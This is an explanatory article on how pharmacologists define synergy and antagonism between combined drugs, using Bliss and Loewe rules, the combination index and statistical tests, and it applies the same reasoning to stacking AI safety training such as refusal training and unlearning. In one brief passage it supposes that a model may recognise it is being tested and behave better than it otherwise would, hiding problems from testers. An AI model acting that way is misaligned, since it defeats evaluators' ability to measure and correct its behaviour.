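# Synergy and antagonism between combined interventions, from drug interaction models to alignment training

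## What it means for two interventions to interact

In pharmacology, two drugs interact when their joint effect differs from what one would expect from the effect of each alone. The combination is synergistic if it does more than expected and antagonistic if it does less. This matters in practice because doctors routinely treat cancer, AIDS and high blood pressure with several drugs at once. AI developers now combine treatments too. They put a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through several rounds of training meant to make it safer, and one round can strengthen or weaken the effect of another. An intervention here means anything people do to a patient, a cell or an AI model to change its behaviour. To judge whether two interventions interact, one must first decide what effect to expect from both together.

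### Why adding the effects fails

Synergy cannot always be defined as an effect greater than the sum of the two separate effects, because that sum may be impossible to reach. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* (Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif, 2017) gives a simple example in which two drugs each kill 60% of the cells in a dish. The sum is 120%, but no treatment can kill more than 100% of the cells.

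Suppose two drugs each kill 60% of cells when given alone, and neither changes which cells the other can kill. Together they kill 60% if they kill the same cells, and 100% if the second drug kills every cell the first one spares. The total can also fall anywhere in between, depending on how much the two sets of vulnerable cells overlap. In none of these cases does either drug help or hinder the other. Adding the two effects gives the right answer only if no cell is vulnerable to both drugs, which is impossible when each kills 60%. Capping the 120% sum at 100% seems too strict, because the pair would then count as antagonistic if it left even a few cells alive.

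Smaller effects raise a different problem, which involves dose, the amount of an intervention applied. A dose-response curve plots effect against dose. For most drugs, low doses do little, then the effect climbs steeply and levels off. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, simulated two drugs that share such a curve. Four units of either drug have an effect of 25%, so the sum predicts 50% for a mixture of four units of each. But eight units of either drug alone have an effect of 91%. If such a mixture reached, say, 70%, it would exceed the sum and appear synergistic, even though eight units of either drug alone would work better. Adding effects is reliable when the curve is a straight line starting at zero, but few drugs have such a curve.

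A claim about interaction needs a no-interaction rule, which is a formula for the joint effect to expect if two interventions neither help nor hinder each other. Pharmacologists usually call this a "reference model" or "null model". Synergy is a joint effect larger than the stated rule predicts, and antagonism is a joint effect smaller than it predicts. The rule has to be stated because the same data can show an interaction under one rule and none under another. Boedeker and Backhaus, in *The scientific assessment of combined effects of risk factors*, describe how epidemiologists ran into this problem. In the same patients, two risk factors may show no interaction when a researcher looks at how many times each one multiplies the risk, but a clear interaction when the researcher looks at how many percentage points each one adds.

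The labels in the literature don't help much here. Roell and colleagues list superadditivity, potentiation and augmentation among the names for synergy, and report that the same no-interaction rule has been called both "response multiplication" and "response addition".

### The four arms

A claim of interaction needs a no-interaction rule and four groups to compare, which trial designers call arms: one gets neither intervention, one gets A, one gets B and one gets both. The untreated arm provides a baseline, since some cells die and some patients recover without treatment. An intervention's effect is the change it makes in a chosen outcome from that baseline. The rule uses the effects of A alone and B alone to predict their combined effect, which is then compared with the effect measured in the arm that gets both. In an illustration by Foucquier and Guedj, drug A has an effect of 30%, drug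 B has an effect of 20%, and the two together have an effect of 65%. Without the arm for B alone, nobody could tell whether B strengthens A or is simply a powerful drug on its own.

Regulators ask for much the same layout. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) recommends a randomised trial with one arm for the combination, one for each drug alone and one for the standard treatment. The standard treatment arm replaces a "neither" arm, because few doctors would leave a cancer patient untreated. The agency wants evidence that each drug contributes to the result, which is a weaker requirement than synergy. It also warns that a drug may improve an early sign used as a trial's outcome, such as the share of patients whose tumours respond, but add nothing to survival or even shorten it. Two drugs can therefore work well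 together on one outcome and badly on another, so a claim of synergy has to name the outcome as well as the rule.

Having four arms is of little help if the researcher never compares the treated arms with one another. A common shortcut is to test each treated arm only against the untreated one. Foucquier and Guedj imagine an extreme case in which each drug alone has a p-value of 5.1%, just missing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the combination has a p-value of 4.9% and just meets it. The shortcut makes the drugs look ineffective alone but effective together. Comparing the combination with each single drug would show that the three results are practically the same.

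### Beating the better of the two

The least demanding no-interaction rule is called highest single agent. It predicts that a combination will do as well as the better of its two parts, which is 30% in the example above. The rule is easy to apply because it needs no dose-response curves, and a combination that exceeds its prediction works better than either drug alone at the doses tested.

A combination that outperforms each of its drugs alone is only weak evidence of synergy. Two drugs that don't influence each other but kill partly different cells will together kill more cells than either does alone. Foucquier and Guedj make an exception for cases where researchers know that one of the drugs has no effect by itself at any dose. If the combination then outperforms the active drug, the inert drug must have made the active one stronger.

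Falling short of the rule is much more informative. Pharmacology has two main no-interaction rules, Bliss independence (multiplying what each intervention leaves behind) and Loewe additivity (treating two drugs as doses of one). *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) notes that neither rule predicts a smaller effect than the better drug achieves alone, as long as a higher dose of each drug means a larger effect. A combination that does worse than its better part is therefore antagonistic under either rule, and antagonism this strong is called suppression.

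Suppose one drug kills 60% of cells and another kills 40%. If the pair kills 50%, the second drug is doing harm and a doctor should drop it. Tang and colleagues call this weak antagonism. If the pair kills only 30%, either drug alone would be better than both, and they call this strong antagonism. They would reserve the word "antagonism" for these two cases. In their scheme, a pair that kills more cells than its better drug alone, but fewer than both main rules predict, would count as not interacting. Under the more usual definition, such a pair is antagonistic, even though the second drug still adds to the effect.

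Tang and colleagues point out that a highly synergistic pair of drugs may still be too weak to treat anyone. A strong pair may get its whole effect from one drug, while the other only eases the first one's side effects.

### From Loewe to Saariselkä

The two main rules developed separately. The pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe and Muischnek formalized the first in 1926, building on an idea that Frei had mentioned in 1913. Chester Bliss, a biometrician, published the second in a 1939 paper on the joint action of poisons. Supporters of the two rules argued for decades over which was correct, sometimes drawing opposite conclusions from the same data.

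In 1992 a group of researchers met at Saariselkä in northern Finland to settle how synergy should be defined. *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* (Wooten, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reports that they could not reconcile the two principles and instead asked authors to say how they had calculated synergy. The group accepted both rules, conceded that no single rule is best for every purpose, and recommended the terms "Bliss synergy" and "Loewe synergy" to distinguish them. They also cautioned that neither rule need match how the drugs really act. A departure from the rule marks a pair as worth studying but does not identify the mechanism.

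Authors are free to choose the rule that predicts the joint effect of two interventions. Those who pick the rule that predicts a smaller joint effect will find synergy more often, and Tang and colleagues see a tendency in the field to do this. They also note that the same combination can be synergistic by one rule and antagonistic by another. Authors can at least choose the rule before running the experiment, which *Network Pharmacology of Natural Products from Computational Prediction to Experimental Validation* requires for any claim of synergy.

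Some combinations fit neither rule. IUPAC's *Quantifying the effects of compound combinations*, a project description from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, mentions pairs that switch between synergy and antagonism as the proportions of the two compounds change. It also mentions pairs that are inactive separately but active together, an effect nobody could predict from the single dose-response curves. IUPAC planned to endorse the Saariselkä terms and recommend a more general method, but abandoned the project in 2008. Researchers have meanwhile proposed many other rules. Wooten and colleagues, who offer one of their own, complain that teams searching for new combinations often calculate every available measure and then have no basis for choosing when the measures conflict.

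Tang and Meyer both worked on these definitions but have since come to doubt how much the definitions matter to patients. *Rethinking the role of synergy calculations* (Meyer, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with colleagues, reviews successful and failed combinations in cancer treatment. It concludes that a combination's success in the clinic depends mainly on how active it is, whether or not it is synergistic, and that antagonistic combinations deserve more study.

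### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps until the model's output suits the developer's purpose.

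Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and some things its developers don't want it to learn. Next, it usually learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, which follows, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on these pairs, without a separate model to score answers. Developers also train many models on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result and reward success. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so later training can alter what earlier training achieved.

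Much safety work happens in these later stages. Refusal training, the most common form of harmlessness training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The term covers several methods with this aim. Developers may show the model examples of refusals to imitate, or run preference optimisation on pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer.

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from the model, so that it has nothing dangerous to reveal if a refusal fails. One method, NPO (negative preference optimisation), treats the unwanted material as a rejected answer and makes the model less likely to produce it. Another, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disrupts the model's internal signals on dangerous subjects and tries to leave them unchanged on everything else.

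Testers usually measure the result by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the bad responses. If the model gives harmful help on 100 requests out of 400, its rate is 25%. The requests correspond to the cells in the dish, and an intervention's effect is the fall in the rate. The experiment again has four arms: the model before either intervention, with only A, with only B, and with both.

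Suppose the starting model gives harmful help on 200 of the 400 requests. Refusal training alone lowers the count to 100, unlearning alone lowers it to 60, and the two together lower it to 80. A developer who tested only the starting model and the finished one would see a fall from 200 to 80 and be satisfied. Testing unlearning alone as well would show suppression, because adding refusal training to unlearning raises the count from 60 to 80.

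Unlike an interaction, a side effect involves only one intervention, so it is simpler to find. If refusal training by itself makes a model less accurate about medicine, it has changed an outcome that its designers were not targeting. Comparing an untreated arm with an arm given refusal training is enough to detect this.

Masking is harder to catch. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. The measured rate of bad responses then falls, though the problem may be as large as before. Adding more arms does not expose this, because testers use the same requests in every arm.

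## Bliss independence: multiplying what each intervention leaves behind

Bliss independence assumes that each drug kills the same fraction of cells whether or not the other is present. If drug A alone kills 40% of the cells in a dish and drug B alone kills 50%, A leaves 60% alive and B kills half of those. That leaves 30% of the original cells, so the pair should kill 70%.

In symbols, let E_A and E_B be the fractions that A and B kill alone, and E_AB the fraction they should kill together. The survivors are

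1 − E_AB = (1 − E_A)(1 − E_B),

and multiplying out the brackets gives

E_AB = E_A + E_B − E_A·E_B.

The last term corrects for double counting. Adding 40% and 50% counts 20% of the cells twice, because either drug alone would have killed them. Demidenko and Miller (2019) point out in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* that a cell can die only once. With the correction, the prediction can never exceed 100%. For two drugs that each kill 60% of cells, it is 84%.

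The Bliss excess is the observed effect minus the predicted one. If the first pair of drugs kills 78% of the cells instead of the predicted 70%, the excess is 8 percentage points, or 0.08, and the pair is synergistic under this rule. If it kills 65%, the excess is −0.05 and the pair is antagonistic. The sign flips when researchers count surviving cells instead of dead ones. *A high-throughput drug combination screen of targeted small molecule inhibitors* (Flobak, Niederdorfer and colleagues, 2019) uses counts of surviving cells, so a negative excess in its tables means synergy.

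### Which cells die

"Independent" is a claim about which cells die. It means that B is as likely to kill a cell that A would spare as one that A would kill. Chester Bliss knew that this need not hold, and allowed for a correlation r between a cell's susceptibility to one drug and its susceptibility to the other. *Drug Combinations*, a review of mathematical methods, gives the full formula. If A is the stronger drug, then

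E_AB = E_A + E_B(1 − E_A)(1 − r).

When the correlation r is 0, this is the ordinary Bliss rule. When r is 1, the weaker drug kills only cells that the stronger one would have killed anyway, so the pair does no better than the stronger drug alone. For drugs that kill 50% and 40% of cells, the prediction falls from 70% to 50% as r rises from 0 to 1. Demidenko and Miller built a related model in which the correlation can also be negative, meaning that cells resistant to one drug tend to be vulnerable to the other. At the negative extreme the two effects add, which gives 90% in this example.

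Most authors set the correlation r to zero and don't revisit that assumption, which affects how a Bliss excess can be interpreted. If the pair kills 60%, one drug may be weakening the other, or the drugs may not affect each other while r is 0.5. Data from the four arms can't distinguish these explanations. Demidenko and Miller don't try to distinguish them, and count any nonzero correlation as synergy or antagonism.

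Bliss independence is often taken to be the rule for drugs with unrelated mechanisms, and this view has some historical basis. Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, wrote of ingredients that "act independently and diversely". Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, went back to the early papers and concluded that the two main rules were meant for different cases, Bliss's for drugs with different toxic actions and Loewe's for drugs that act on the same site. They also cite simulations of drugs binding to their targets, in which a version of Bliss independence correctly predicted the joint effect of drugs with different targets.

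Still, two drugs with unrelated mechanisms can spare the same cells. Nyhoegen and colleagues mention that beta-lactams, ciprofloxacin and rifampicin, which belong to different classes of antibiotic, act only on metabolically active bacteria. Suppose a fifth of the bacteria in a culture are dormant, and two such antibiotics each kill all the others. Each drug kills 80%, so the rule predicts that the pair will kill 96%, but it kills only 80%. The pair therefore shows a large Bliss antagonism, although neither drug has hindered the other.

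Tang and colleagues go further and object to any choice of rule based on mechanism. As researchers learn more about how drugs work, they come to expect interactions that once surprised them, and a judgment of synergy or antagonism that depended on the known mechanism would have to change too.

### Why large screens use it

For each pair of drugs, the Bliss rule needs the effects of A, B and the combination, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1 relative to untreated cells. One dose of each drug is enough, whereas Loewe additivity requires a dose-response curve for each drug. *Use of multiple pharmacodynamic measures to deconstruct the Nix-TB regimen*, a study of tuberculosis treatment in mice, gives this difference as its reason for using Bliss.

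Testing at a single dose saves a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs. Flobak and colleagues tested all 171 possible pairs of 19 cancer drugs on eight cancer cell lines, which made 1,368 combinations of drug pair and cell line, each tested at five doses. Demidenko and Miller consider a single-dose test a sensible first step even when a fuller study will follow. Two drugs may be synergistic only at particular doses, and an analysis that fits whole dose-response curves can miss this.

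Roell and colleagues report the objection that Bliss independence should hold along the whole dose-response curve but often may not. It can even indicate an interaction between a drug and itself, which is the case that Loewe additivity starts from. But its simplicity makes it attractive well beyond pharmacology, and the same arithmetic works for the share of harmful requests that a language model helps with.

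### Where the formula goes wrong

The derivation treats an effect as the probability that a cell dies. Many laboratories instead measure how much a drug slows the growth of a culture, and a growth rate is not a probability. If A kills cells at a steady rate a and B at a steady rate b, the fractions that survive each drug alone after a time t are e^(−at) and e^(−bt). Their product is e^(−(a + b)t), so multiplying the surviving fractions is equivalent to adding the kill rates.

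For this reason Russ and Kishony (2018), in *Additivity of inhibitory effects in multidrug combinations*, add the two effects when they measure growth rate, and multiply only when they measure yield, the total amount of growth. If A slows growth by 40% and B by 50%, adding predicts that the pair will slow it by 90%, and multiplying predicts 70%. A pair that slows growth by 80% is then antagonistic if the effects are added and synergistic if they are multiplied, and both calculations are called Bliss. *Prevalent Synergy and Antagonism Among Antibiotics and Biocides in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* adds effects on growth rate, while *Mechanistic insights into the monotherapy and combination potential of FEN1 inhibition* (2025), which reports a screen of one cancer compound with 53 partners, multiplies them.

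Nyhoegen and colleagues point out that adding rates makes the predicted killing increase indefinitely with the number of drugs, which seems implausible. They also found that their own formulas for division and death rates don't reproduce Bliss's multiplication of survival probabilities, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. One way around this is to apply Bliss's rule to events that do have probabilities. *Phenotype-based probabilistic analysis of heterogeneous responses to cancer drugs* applies it to both the chance that a cell dies within a very short interval and the chance that a drug blocks a division that would otherwise have happened.

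Measuring the single drugs and the pair at different times can make drugs that don't interact look synergistic. Suppose two drugs each kill cells at a steady rate. The first leaves 60% of cells alive after one day and 36% after two, while the second leaves 50% and then 25%. If the drugs don't interact, the rule correctly predicts that the pair will leave 30% alive after one day and 9% after two. A researcher who compares the one-day results for the single drugs with the two-day result for the pair will find 21 percentage points more killing than the rule predicts.

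Measuring everything on the same day removes this error, but the result can still depend on which day is chosen. In the tuberculosis study, the interaction between the drugs bedaquiline and pretomanid grew and fluctuated at first and settled only by day 11. It also depended on the outcome measured. The pair was antagonistic when the researchers counted live bacteria, but close to Bliss independence when they used a marker of how actively the bacteria make RNA.

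The calculation also has to account for cells that die without treatment. Suppose 90% of untreated cells survive, compared with 54% of cells given drug A and 45% of cells given drug B. Multiplying the two drug figures gives 24.3%, but this counts the natural deaths twice. Demidenko and Miller divide each figure by survival in the untreated arm, which gives 60% for A and 50% for B. If the drugs act independently, the pair should leave 30% of the cells that would have survived untreated, or 27% of all cells. In their notation, with S for the surviving fraction and C for the untreated control, independence means S_A·S_B = S_C·S_AB.

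They drop this correction when they turn to patients. For two melanoma drugs, nivolumab and ipilimumab, they predict the share of patients who survive on both as 1 − (1 − S_A)(1 − S_B), where S_A and S_B are the shares who survive on each drug alone. This formula treats every patient who survives on a drug as saved by it, including those who would have lived without it. If half of all patients survive a disease for a year without treatment, the formula predicts that 75% will survive on two useless drugs, so the actual 50% would count as antagonism. Their conclusion that the melanoma drugs acted independently is therefore hard to interpret.

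Treated cells can also do better than untreated ones. Their surviving fraction is then above 1 and the drug's effect is negative, so neither can be a probability. Flobak and colleagues capped such fractions at 1 before applying the formula.

### Three or more interventions

The rule extends to any number of interventions by multiplying in another surviving fraction for each. For three,

E_ABC = 1 − (1 − E_A)(1 − E_B)(1 − E_C).

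If a third drug that kills 20% is added to the pair that kill 40% and 50%, predicted survival is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the three should kill 76%. *Not Only a Formulation*, a study of an insect-killing fungus and the emulsion that carries it, treats natural mortality the same way, as one more independent cause of death. This works as long as the figures for the other causes exclude natural deaths.

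A departure from the three-way prediction may come entirely from one pair. Suppose A and B together leave 20% of cells instead of the predicted 30%, and C, which leaves 80%, interacts with neither. All three then leave 16% instead of 24%, but C contributes nothing to this synergy. *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* distinguishes the net interaction, which is the whole departure from the single-drug prediction, from the emergent interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the contributions of the pairs. Here the net interaction is 8 points and the emergent interaction is zero. Measuring both takes eight arms, which are each drug alone, each pair, all three together and no drug.

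Emergent interactions may often be small. *Prediction of drug cocktail effects when the number of measurements is limited* compares trios of drugs with their pairs in two human cancer cell lines. The trios mostly interacted in the same direction as their pairs, and only one clearly differed in direction from all three of its pairs.

Russ and Kishony tested the rule on larger mixtures by growing *E. coli*, two other species of bacteria and baker's yeast in 172 combinations of up to ten drugs. Bliss independence stayed accurate on average as the number of drugs increased, whether they summed the drugs' effects on growth rate or multiplied them. Individual pairs often departed from it, some towards synergy and some towards antagonism, so the result supports using the rule as a baseline for large mixtures but gives much less support for using it to predict the effect of any one pair.

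### From an excess to a verdict

Experiments almost never give an excess of exactly zero. The excess combines the errors of at least three measurements, so it is noisier than any one of them. Suppose each surviving fraction has a typical random error of 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). For the drugs that kill 40% and 50%, the excess then has an error of about 6 points. If no pair in a screen of 1,368 cases interacted, about one in ten cases, or some 140, would still appear synergistic by 8 points or more. Averaging three independent repeats would reduce these false discoveries to about 20.

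Flobak and colleagues guarded against this with two requirements. The average excess had to reach 8 points, close to the 8% by which their repeated measurements typically varied. It also had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter in proportion to the number of cases tested. Only 55 of the 1,368 cases (4%) met both requirements. In a follow-up with six pairs, they dropped both and counted any average excess on the synergistic side of zero, on the grounds that they had tested five times as many dose combinations. Testing more doses makes the average steadier, but noise alone would still put about half of all non-interacting pairs on that side.

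Other laboratories use different thresholds for synergy. *β-Hydroxybutyrate Inhibits Angiogenesis, Suppresses Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Growth* (2026) counts any excess above zero. *Mechanistic Language Modeling and Oxygenated 3D Screening Reveal Berberine and Enzalutamide Synergy* (2026) requires more than 0.1, and also requires the pair to beat enzalutamide, the established drug, alone. *Mevalonate pathway activation in Ewing sarcoma reveals a 3D-specific synergy* (2026) requires more than 0.2, to allow for experimental noise. The wide margin makes sense because one of the study's two scores is the highest excess in a grid of doses, and the highest of many noisy numbers is usually too high. A pair with an excess of 0.15 would exceed the first two thresholds but not the third.

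A fixed threshold takes no account of how much the measurements in a particular experiment vary. A statistical test does. *In Vitro Assessment of Fluconazole and Cyclosporine A Antifungal Activities* (2025) declares an interaction only if the 95% confidence interval for the excess, calculated from three repeats, lies entirely on one side of zero. Demidenko and Miller take logarithms first, which turns the product into a sum. Under independence,

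ln S_A + ln S_B − ln S_C − ln S_AB = 0,

and a version of the familiar t-test can check whether the measured total differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Some apparent synergies were not statistically significant under this test. Demidenko and Miller applied it to breast cancer cells that had received two drugs, with three repeats in each of the four arms. The rule predicted 65% more surviving cells than remained after the combined treatment, but the repeats varied so much that the p-value was 0.129. In water fleas exposed to nickel and copper salts, an apparent synergy of 17% had a p-value of 0.172. Neither result shows that the two agents act independently, because the test can easily miss a sizeable interaction when there are only three or four repeats per arm.

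Large screens can make up for few repeats by pooling data across drug pairs. If Bliss independence holds for most pairs, the logarithm of each pair's survival is the sum of two numbers, one for each drug, and a researcher can estimate each drug's number from all the pairs that include it. *Statistical assessment and visualization of synergies for large-scale sparse drug combination datasets* describes a method of this kind that reduces noise and gives each combination a p-value without single-drug measurements.

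Screens designed to find synergy may discard evidence of antagonism. *Network-driven cancer cell avatars for combination discovery and biomarker identification* (2024) sets every negative Bliss score to zero before summarising the results, so two drugs that badly hinder each other look the same as two that don't interact.

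## Loewe additivity: treating two drugs as doses of one

Loewe additivity starts from a sham combination, in which a researcher divides one drug between two vials and tests the contents together as though they were two drugs. A drug cannot be synergistic or antagonistic with itself, so 5 mg from each vial should have the same effect as 10 mg of the drug. Loewe's rule applies the same reasoning to two different drugs by treating one as a more concentrated version of the other.

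### From a sham combination to an equation

Suppose 10 mg of drug A kills half the cells in a dish, and so does 4 mg of drug B. If B behaves like concentrated A, each milligram of B can replace 2.5 mg of A. A mixture of 5 mg of A and 2 mg of B is then equivalent to 10 mg of A, so it should also kill half the cells.

Roell and colleagues set out the general argument. Choose an effect, such as killing half the cells. Let A be the dose of drug A that achieves it alone, and B the dose of drug B that achieves it alone. One unit of drug B is worth A/B units of drug A, so a mixture of a units of drug A and b units of drug B is worth a + b·A/B units of drug A. The mixture reaches the chosen effect when this total equals A:

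a + b·A/B = A.

Dividing both sides by A gives the Loewe equation,

a/A + b/B = 1.

Each term is the fraction of a full dose that the mixture contains. Half a dose of each drug satisfies the equation, and so does a quarter of one with three quarters of the other. A third drug adds a term c/C.

The equation gives the doses that reach a given effect. Predicting the effect of given doses is harder because A and B change with the effect, so a researcher has to search, usually by computer, for the effect at which the two fractions add up to 1. This search requires a full dose-response curve for each drug. The rule also requires doses, and it is not at all clear what would count as a dose of safety training.

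Exchanging one drug for another makes most sense when both act on the same target and differ only in potency (how little of the drug produces a given effect). *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) recommends the Loewe score mainly for such pairs. The derivation also assumes a fixed exchange rate, so that 1 mg of B replaces 2.5 mg of A whether the doses are large or small. Roell and colleagues cite critics who consider a fixed rate the exception.

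### Lines of equal effect

Loewe's equation describes a straight line on a graph of drug A's dose against drug B's. In the example, the line runs from 10 mg of A alone to 4 mg of B alone, and every mixture on it should kill half the cells. Pharmacologists call a line of equal effect an isobole. If 3 mg of A with 1 mg of B kills half the cells, that mixture lies below the line and the pair is synergistic by Loewe's rule. If killing half the cells takes 8 mg of A with 3 mg of B, the mixture lies above the line and the pair is antagonistic.

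Roell and colleagues trace such graphs back to work by Fraser in the late nineteenth century, decades before Loewe. Each graph covers only one effect level, and the same pair of drugs may fall below the line for a 50% effect but above the line for a 90% effect. The line also doesn't account for measurement error. Steel and Peckham later drew a band around it, the "envelope of additivity", so that small departures would no longer count as interactions.

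### The combination index

Chou and Talalay's combination index reduces the graph to one number, the left side of Loewe's equation, a/A + b/B, calculated from the doses that actually produced the chosen effect. For 3 mg of A with 1 mg of B, the index is 3/10 + 1/4 = 0.55, so the mixture needs only 55% of the dose that Loewe's rule predicts. Chou's *Drug combination studies and their synergy quantification using the Chou-Talalay method* (2010) defines an index below 1 as synergy and above 1 as antagonism. Roell and colleagues counted more than 7,000 citations of the method by 2017, and Wooten and colleagues report that its advocates have proposed it to US health agencies as the standard definition of synergy.

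To find A and B, the method assumes that each drug follows the median-effect equation,

f_a/f_u = (D/D_m)^m.

Here f_a is the fraction of cells that the drug affects, f_u is the fraction it leaves unaffected, D is the dose, D_m is the dose that affects half the cells, and m sets the steepness of the curve. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to fit to a few measurements:

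log(f_a/f_u) = m·log D − m·log D_m.

Chou derives the equation from the law of mass action, which chemists use to calculate how much of a drug binds to its target.

The logarithms magnify small errors at the ends of the curve. Recording an effect of 1% as 2% moves a point as far as recording 33% as 50%. If treated cells outgrow untreated ones, the effect is negative and has no logarithm, so the measurement can't be used. The equation also assumes that a large enough dose affects every cell. Wooten and colleagues show that it fits poorly when a drug's effect levels off before all cells are affected, and that the index can then be biased towards either synergy or antagonism.

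Twarog, Connelly and Shelat (2020), in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations*, tested the index on simulated pairs that followed Loewe's rule, so any finding of synergy or antagonism was an error. They counted an index below 0.5 as synergy and one above 2 as antagonism. Even with a better way of fitting the curves, the index was biased towards antagonism at the 99% effect level when one drug had a steeper curve than the other. Because the pairs followed Loewe's rule, this bias came from estimating A and B from noisy data.

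Yadav, Wennerberg and colleagues (2015) point out in *Searching for Drug Synergy in Complex Dose–Response Landscapes* that the index's scale is also lopsided. Synergy falls between 0 and 1, while antagonism can take any value above 1. If one pair needs half the expected dose and another needs twice the expected dose, their average index is 1.25, which looks antagonistic.

### One drug, two verdicts

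Solving the median-effect equation for the affected fraction gives the Hill curve, the usual model of how effect rises with dose. If one unit is the dose that affects half the cells, the curve is

E(d) = d^n/(1 + d^n),

where n, the Hill slope, sets the steepness.

A full dose, d = 1, has an effect of 50% whatever the slope. If we split it into two halves and treat them as two drugs, Loewe's rule correctly predicts 50%. With a slope of n = 3, each half-dose has an effect of 0.125/1.125, or 11%. Bliss independence multiplies the fractions left over, 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79, and predicts 21%, so the actual 50% looks like strong synergy. With n = 0.5, each half-dose has an effect of 41%, Bliss independence predicts 66%, and the same 50% looks like antagonism.

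| Hill slope n | Effect of each half-dose | Bliss prediction | Actual effect of full dose | Bliss excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 21% | 50% | +29 points |
| 1 | 33% | 56% | 50% | −6 points |
| 0.5 | 41% | 66% | 50% | −16 points |

Half a dose kills few cells by itself when the dose-response curve is steep, but it brings many others close to the point where the other half can kill them. If the curve is shallow, half a dose already produces most of the full dose's effect. Bliss independence accounts for neither case because it assumes that each half-dose kills the same fraction of the cells still alive.

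Ordinary statistical tests for interaction can go wrong in the same way. They typically fit a separate curve for each drug, add the two, and check whether an extra interaction term improves the fit. This procedure finds an interaction between two identical chemicals whenever their dose-response curve bends, as Anceschi, Huayta and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing Additivity of Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-induced Neurotoxicity in Caenorhabditis elegans Assays*.

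Twarog and colleagues measured the bias in Bliss scores by simulating drugs mixed with themselves over a grid of doses. The average effect fell 10.3% short of the Bliss prediction at a slope of 0.5 and exceeded it by 2.8% at a slope of 4. These averages are smaller than the gaps in the table because the grid includes very low and very high doses, where the two rules nearly agree.

They then simulated pairs of different drugs that followed Loewe's rule, with a measurement error of 5 percentage points. As laboratories often do, they set the thresholds for synergy and antagonism from sham combinations. Bliss scoring still classified nearly 40% of pairs as antagonistic when both slopes were below 1, and 13–16% as synergistic when both were above 3. When they set the thresholds using only drugs with shallower curves, it classified more than half of the pairs with the steepest curves as synergistic.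 These classifications are errors only if one accepts Loewe's rule as the definition of no interaction.

The same pattern appears in real data. In Merck's screen of 22,410 cancer drug combinations, Twarog and colleagues found that Bliss scores rose with the steepness of the two drugs' curves, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.36 for the combination index.

The two rules do agree for one kind of curve. If each extra unit of a drug kills the same fraction of the cells still alive, its effect is

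E(d) = 1 − exp(−kd),

where k is the drug's potency. Under Bliss independence, doses a and b of two such drugs leave a surviving fraction of

exp(−k_A·a) × exp(−k_B·b) = exp(−(k_A·a + k_B·b)).

Under Loewe's rule, the doses that reach an effect E alone are A = −ln(1 − E)/k_A and B = −ln(1 − E)/k_B. Putting them into a/A + b/B = 1 gives

k_A·a + k_B·b = −ln(1 − E),

so the surviving fraction 1 − E is again exp(−(k_A·a + k_B·b)). With this curve, half of the 50% dose leaves 71% of the cells alive, and 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.50, as it should be. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes that multiplying surviving fractions is the same as adding their logarithms. On this curve the logarithm is proportional to the dose, so adding logarithms amounts to adding doses.

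Few real drugs follow this curve closely, and the rules often disagree. Asiaee, Long and colleagues (2026), in *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, compared four scoring methods on 391,652 dose grids from a public database. Loewe and Bliss scores correlated at only 0.33. Depending on the pair of methods, 21–34% of the grids were synergistic by one and antagonistic by the other. Some of these conflicts probably involve drug pairs that hardly interact, since a little noise can flip the sign of a score close to zero. But the methods also disagreed about the strongest cases. Only about half the grids in the top 5% by Loewe score were also in the top 5% by ZIP, a newer method.

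In other cases the rules differ only on the strength of an interaction. Anceschi and colleagues exposed nematode worms to lead and to benzo[a]pyrene, a common air pollutant, and scored the damage to 7,558 neurons. The two poisons were strongly synergistic by a version of Loewe's rule that lets the exchange rate vary, but only moderately synergistic by Bliss independence. The synergy occurred mainly when moderate doses of benzo[a]pyrene were combined with high doses of lead.

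### When no dose is large enough

Loewe's equation does not work as written if one drug cannot produce the chosen effect at any dose. If drug B does nothing by itself but makes drug A stronger, for example, there is no dose B to divide by. One solution is to treat B as infinite, which makes b/B zero and leaves a/A = 1. Under additivity, the pair should then have no more effect than drug A alone, so any extra effect is synergy.

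Unequal maximum effects are harder to handle. In an example by Yadav and colleagues, two drugs have maximum effects of 40% and 50%. At the doses tested, they achieve 30% and 40% alone and 60% together. Neither drug can reach 60% alone at any dose, so the combination index is undefined. Reasoning from a sham combination predicts an effect of 40% or 50%, depending on which drug one starts from. Bliss independence predicts 58%, so by that standard the pair is barely synergistic.

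Yadav and colleagues suggest that this problem attracted little attention because researchers used to combine drugs they already knew to be effective. Large screens include many drugs that are weak at the doses tested. In a screen of 466 drugs, each paired with the lymphoma drug ibrutinib, Yadav and colleagues could not calculate the combination index for 135 pairs. Asiaee and colleagues got no usable Loewe score in 20.9% of experiments because the single-drug curve fits had failed or given meaningless values. This is a serious gap because such screens are meant to find pairs that do more than either drug can achieve alone.

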